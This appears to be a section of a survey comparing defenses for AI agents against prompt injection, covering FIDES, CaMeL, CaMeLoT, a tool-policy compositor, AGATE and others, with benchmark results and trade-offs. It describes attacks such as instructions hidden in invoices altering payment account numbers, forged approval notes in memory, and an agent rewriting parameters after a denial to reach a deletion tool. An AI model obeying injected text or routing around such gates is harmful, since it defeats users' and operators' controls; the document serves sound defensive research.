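### FIDES: hiding untrusted data from the planner

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies such labels to agents while trying to keep them useful. Its main idea is to keep restricted data out of the context of the model that plans the next step:

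1. A tool returns its result with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the context's, the harness stores the value in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass that variable to another tool. The harness fills in the value and checks its label before running the call.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden value, it can put a question to a second model that has no tools, and can limit the answer to a fixed format such as yes or no.

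In the payment task, the employee has named the supplier, so `find_supplier` returns a trusted account number. The amount on the invoice stays in a variable. If the company requires a trusted account number but accepts an untrusted amount, the genuine payment goes through. But FIDES gives a tool's result the labels of its arguments, so the account number would also be untrusted if the agent had looked up a name it found in the PDF.

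The fixed answer format helps when the agent's next step depends on untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any of three emails requests one. The second model reads the emails and answers yes or no. A stranger's email can still influence that answer, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. But none succeeded against an ordinary agent with labels and the same kind of policy checks either. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies off. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the data mainly affected how much work the agent could still do.

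| Tasks completed with no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, these rates are about 84%, 42% and 50%. The paper's main result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks, comes from comparing the last two. FIDES's rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

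The result of zero successful injections also depends on how the researchers labelled the data and counted successes. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so the labels fitted the attacks by design. A company that labels its own data could miss a field. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand and discounted some reported successes, including attacks that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. A malicious email could still make the second model produce an empty summary.

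FIDES doesn't stop implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that stopping them would essentially mean banning any outwardly visible tool call after the agent has read something confidential.

Some of the lost work was avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent listed all the channels even though the request named the one it needed, and the list made its context untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with a planner called Prudentia, which receives the policies and tracks its own label, so it can avoid a step that would block a later one. It can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data or approve a particular call. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict combining rule but changes the monitor around it. APPA confines information in the model's prompt but can't undo an email or payment that has already been sent.

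### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as names or dates from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call.

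An instruction hidden in an invoice never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step that emails the customer list, but it can still change a value, such as the account number. The payment tool's policy therefore has to reject account numbers from outside documents.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. In a later test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed only 49 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model might reduce those failures. But CaMeL and the researchers' own extension of it both blocked 17 legitimate tasks. The test had no unprotected agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall CaMeL caused.

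*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that writing the plan in Python, even a restricted version, also makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow, because the language has features such as variables without fixed types.

Writing the plan first is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they don't know what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) handles this with plans that include branches for common surprises, such as cookie notices. It found that performance depended mainly on the planner's quality. Attackers could exploit the branches by manipulating the screen so that the agent takes the wrong one. The paper tests redundant checks against this attack.

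### Checking the set of tools before the session starts

Microsoft researchers have also proposed the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, a check that runs before the agent makes any calls (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*). Each tool has a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, whether that data may leave the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, which parts of the network it may run in, how long a session may last, and which standard security controls apply.

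When a session starts, the compositor merges the policies of all the requested tools. It takes the highest sensitivity level, the shortest session length and only the parts of the network that every tool allows. If any tool's policy forbids sending data out, the merged policy forbids it for the whole session. Adding a tool therefore never loosens the merged policy.

The compositor examines the full set because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone suits all three.

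The compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the session's most sensitive data. Taint mode drops that requirement but still keeps anything above the public level away from tools that send data out. Schneider and colleagues applied both modes to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies.

| Mode | Policy pairs refused | Policy triples refused |
|---|---|---|
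| Clearance | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 535 of 560 (95.5%) |
| Taint | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

These figures are the shares of possible combinations that the compositor refused. They don't measure attacks stopped, because the researchers ran no attacks in this test. The researchers acknowledge that the figures depend on the catalogue. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 refused pairs failed simply because the two policies had different sensitivity levels. If all the tools had the same level and none sent data out, the same algorithm might refuse almost nothing.

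A high refusal rate could also mean the agent can't do its job. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, in both modes. Web search and file reading can't share a session in either mode, because the catalogue rates file reading as confidential and web search sends data out. That restriction would stop an agent from running a stranger's patch, but it would also stop it from finding and installing a genuine one. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions with separate checks, which moves the problem to whatever carries data from one session to the next.

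During the session, the compositor raises a sensitivity label as the agent reads data and ends the session before a forbidden transfer. The researchers illustrate this with three scenarios but report no measured test. In one, an agent queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. Under the catalogue's labels, the check at the start would apparently have refused this session because it combines a confidential database tool with an outside-facing one. The scenario therefore illustrates only the runtime check, not the two phases working together.

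The policies record secrecy but not trust, so the compositor cannot directly detect a forged account number. It would allow an internal invoice reader and an internal payment tool in the same session.

### AGATE: matching data and limiting approvals

When assigning labels, FIDES treats everything in the context as a possible influence on what the model writes. AGATE, the system from Zhang and colleagues, instead uses 12-character text fingerprints to flag only source text that appears in an outgoing call. Unrelated calls can therefore continue after the agent has read something untrusted or secret.

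The company's operator sets rules outside the conversation for which tools the agent may use, which files need protection and which destinations are acceptable.

An AGATE approval covers only the exact arguments, applies to a single session, and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the agent repeats an operation on the same target across a protected boundary, the gate requires a new approval, even if the old one has uses left. The operator can also set a total budget, which would catch the ten small transfers that together exceed a limit. But each budget covers a single grant, so several grants could still add up to more than the company intended.

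To keep an agent from saving a forged approval and later trusting it, AGATE holds supported changes to protected memory files as drafts until the operator accepts them. A claim in those files never counts as approval.

In a mailbox clean-up test, a forged note claimed that the user had given standing permission for permanent deletion. AGATE denied a call because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the parameters and its next call reached the simulated deletion tool. Labels like those in FIDES would survive rewriting because they don't depend on the exact wording.

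Matching causes false alarms too. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and AGATE issued eight denials across six of them. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two from misleading matches on file names, and one from a transfer that did break the configured rule. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks the agent completed, and it may have finished some of the six another way, so six in 11 isn't a failure rate.

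The evidence that AGATE stops attacks is also limited. Zhang and colleagues explain how it could block the credential in the DNS record, but they measured that chain only without the gate. In the main set of monitored runs, the gate could block calls on one of the two platforms and only recorded its findings on the other.

### Rules on the order of calls

Data labels can't protect the patent application, because that chain involved no untrusted data and no outgoing transfer. Preventing this kind of harm requires a rule about the sequence of calls.

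CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, adds such rules to CaMeL. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool checks each path before the agent calls any tools. In their example, an agent helps a security team and may disconnect a computer from the network. One rule reads:

AG(call_isolate_host ⇒ request_ir_approval_called)

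AG means "at every point on every path", and "ir" stands for incident response. The rule requires the plan to request the response team's approval before isolating a computer. It doesn't require the team to grant it, so another check must stop the agent if the team refuses. Other rules can cover steps that must happen later, such as resolving or escalating every ticket the agent opens. If a plan breaks a rule, the verification tool returns the offending path, which the model can use to repair the plan.

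Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and, for each, an unsafe plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved tainted data. The researchers expected this because they had designed the rules to go beyond CaMeL's checks. The test therefore shows what kinds of rules CaMeLoT can express, but does not measure how often it would catch mistakes in practice. In another test, a user said time was short and told the agent to skip approval. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, which suggests that such rules can also stop some explicit attempts to bypass a check.

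Checking the plan in advance has limits. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are known only when the agent runs, so CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies and leaves the rest to CaMeL. It also simplifies loops, which can make it reject a safe plan. A chain can also span several requests, as in the patent application case, where the user made three. If the system checked a new plan for each request, no plan would contain the whole chain.

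*Sapien* checks the history while the agent works. A policy describes the permitted sequences of calls, and the system allows a new call only if the history plus that call could begin a permitted sequence. Policies can store values from one step and use them in a later one. In the refund task, for example, a policy could record the sender and amount from `list_transactions`, then allow `send_money` only to that sender and for that amount. Some conditions are hard to state formally, so the policy language also accepts conditions in plain English, but a language model evaluates these, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

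*Sapien* checks a call after the model proposes it. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), applies its rules on order and state while the model generates the call, so the model produces only calls that comply.

For agents that run shell commands, the harness also has to determine what each command does. Filters that examine only a command's text are easy to get around, as Zhong and colleagues found in reports of harness failures. *Tether* (2026) instead traces the low-level operations a command performs and makes its effects permanent only if the policy allows them. In its example, an agent uploads a report, the report then becomes sensitive because of confidential inventory data, and the agent runs the identical command again. *Tether* allows the first upload and denies the second.

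All these systems depend on someone writing the right rule. Even a rule against deleting the last copy of a document would have saved the patent application only if the harness could identify the last copy.

### How the designs compare

The costs in this table come from different tests, so they don't rank the designs.

| Design | Catches | Misses | Measured cost | Who writes the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
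| FIDES | Untrusted or confidential data on its way to a protected sink | Implicit flows; harmful sequences of trusted requests | About 50% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without checks | Developers label each tool's data and set general policies |
| CaMeL | The same flows, plus instructions that would change the plan | Wrong order; required steps that never happen | 49 of 97 tasks completed in a later test | Developers write policy functions for tools |
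| Compositor | Sensitive data and outside-facing tools in one session | Forged data; destructive sequences | 42.5% or 79.2% of policy pairs refused; task completion not measured | Tool developers, within limits set by a central security team |
| AGATE | Copied data; forged or altered approvals; repeated operations | Rewritten data | Denials in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios; task completion not measured | The operator |
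| CaMeLoT | Wrong order and missing steps within a plan | Facts known only at run time | 51 of 97 tasks completed, without CaMeL's own checks | Security staff, with optional help from a model |

Schneider and colleagues give the most detailed discussion of who writes the policies. They want a central team to set minimum levels and audit the results, because a tool's developer knows best what the tool does but has a reason to make its policy as permissive as possible. When the compositor refuses a combination, it reports which policy caused the refusal, so the people involved know where to start.

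### Does strict tracking block too much useful work?

Good evidence supports this objection. Adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent halved the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes an even simpler system with a single taint mark for the whole session. Under this system, a coding agent that has read an outside bug report can no longer edit files or run the project's tests, so it can't fix the bug. The check itself adds little computing time, typically about 0.3 milliseconds according to the paper.

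Schneider and colleagues reply that a leak is the more serious error because nobody can take it back, while someone will notice a blocked task and can correct the policy. This is a good reason to refuse by default when an action can't be undone. But the argument depends on people responding to a refusal by improving the policy. The reports of users disabling sandboxes after repeated interruptions suggest that some will switch the check off instead.

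Much of the lost work comes from crude tracking, and more precise tracking can recover some of it. By hiding untrusted data, FIDES raised completion from 37% to 59% on the office tasks and from 20% to 48% on the Slack tasks, and no real injections succeeded in either case. Its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model. AGATE produced four fewer false denials after Zhang and colleagues stopped it from scanning descriptions that never leave the harness. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* proposes finer labels, which let the agent continue from a structured summary of the bug report and treat isolated tests differently from arbitrary commands.

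The choice of policy also affects performance. On the travel tasks, turning the checks on did not hurt the ordinary agent's performance, because the policy let many tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on these tasks because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables.

More precise labels can't recover every task, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A label can't show whether the user would approve of those instructions, so a person has to decide. Labels can make that decision easier. For example, when the harness asks "Pay £480 to the stationery supplier?", it could add that the account number came from an emailed PDF and doesn't match the company's records.
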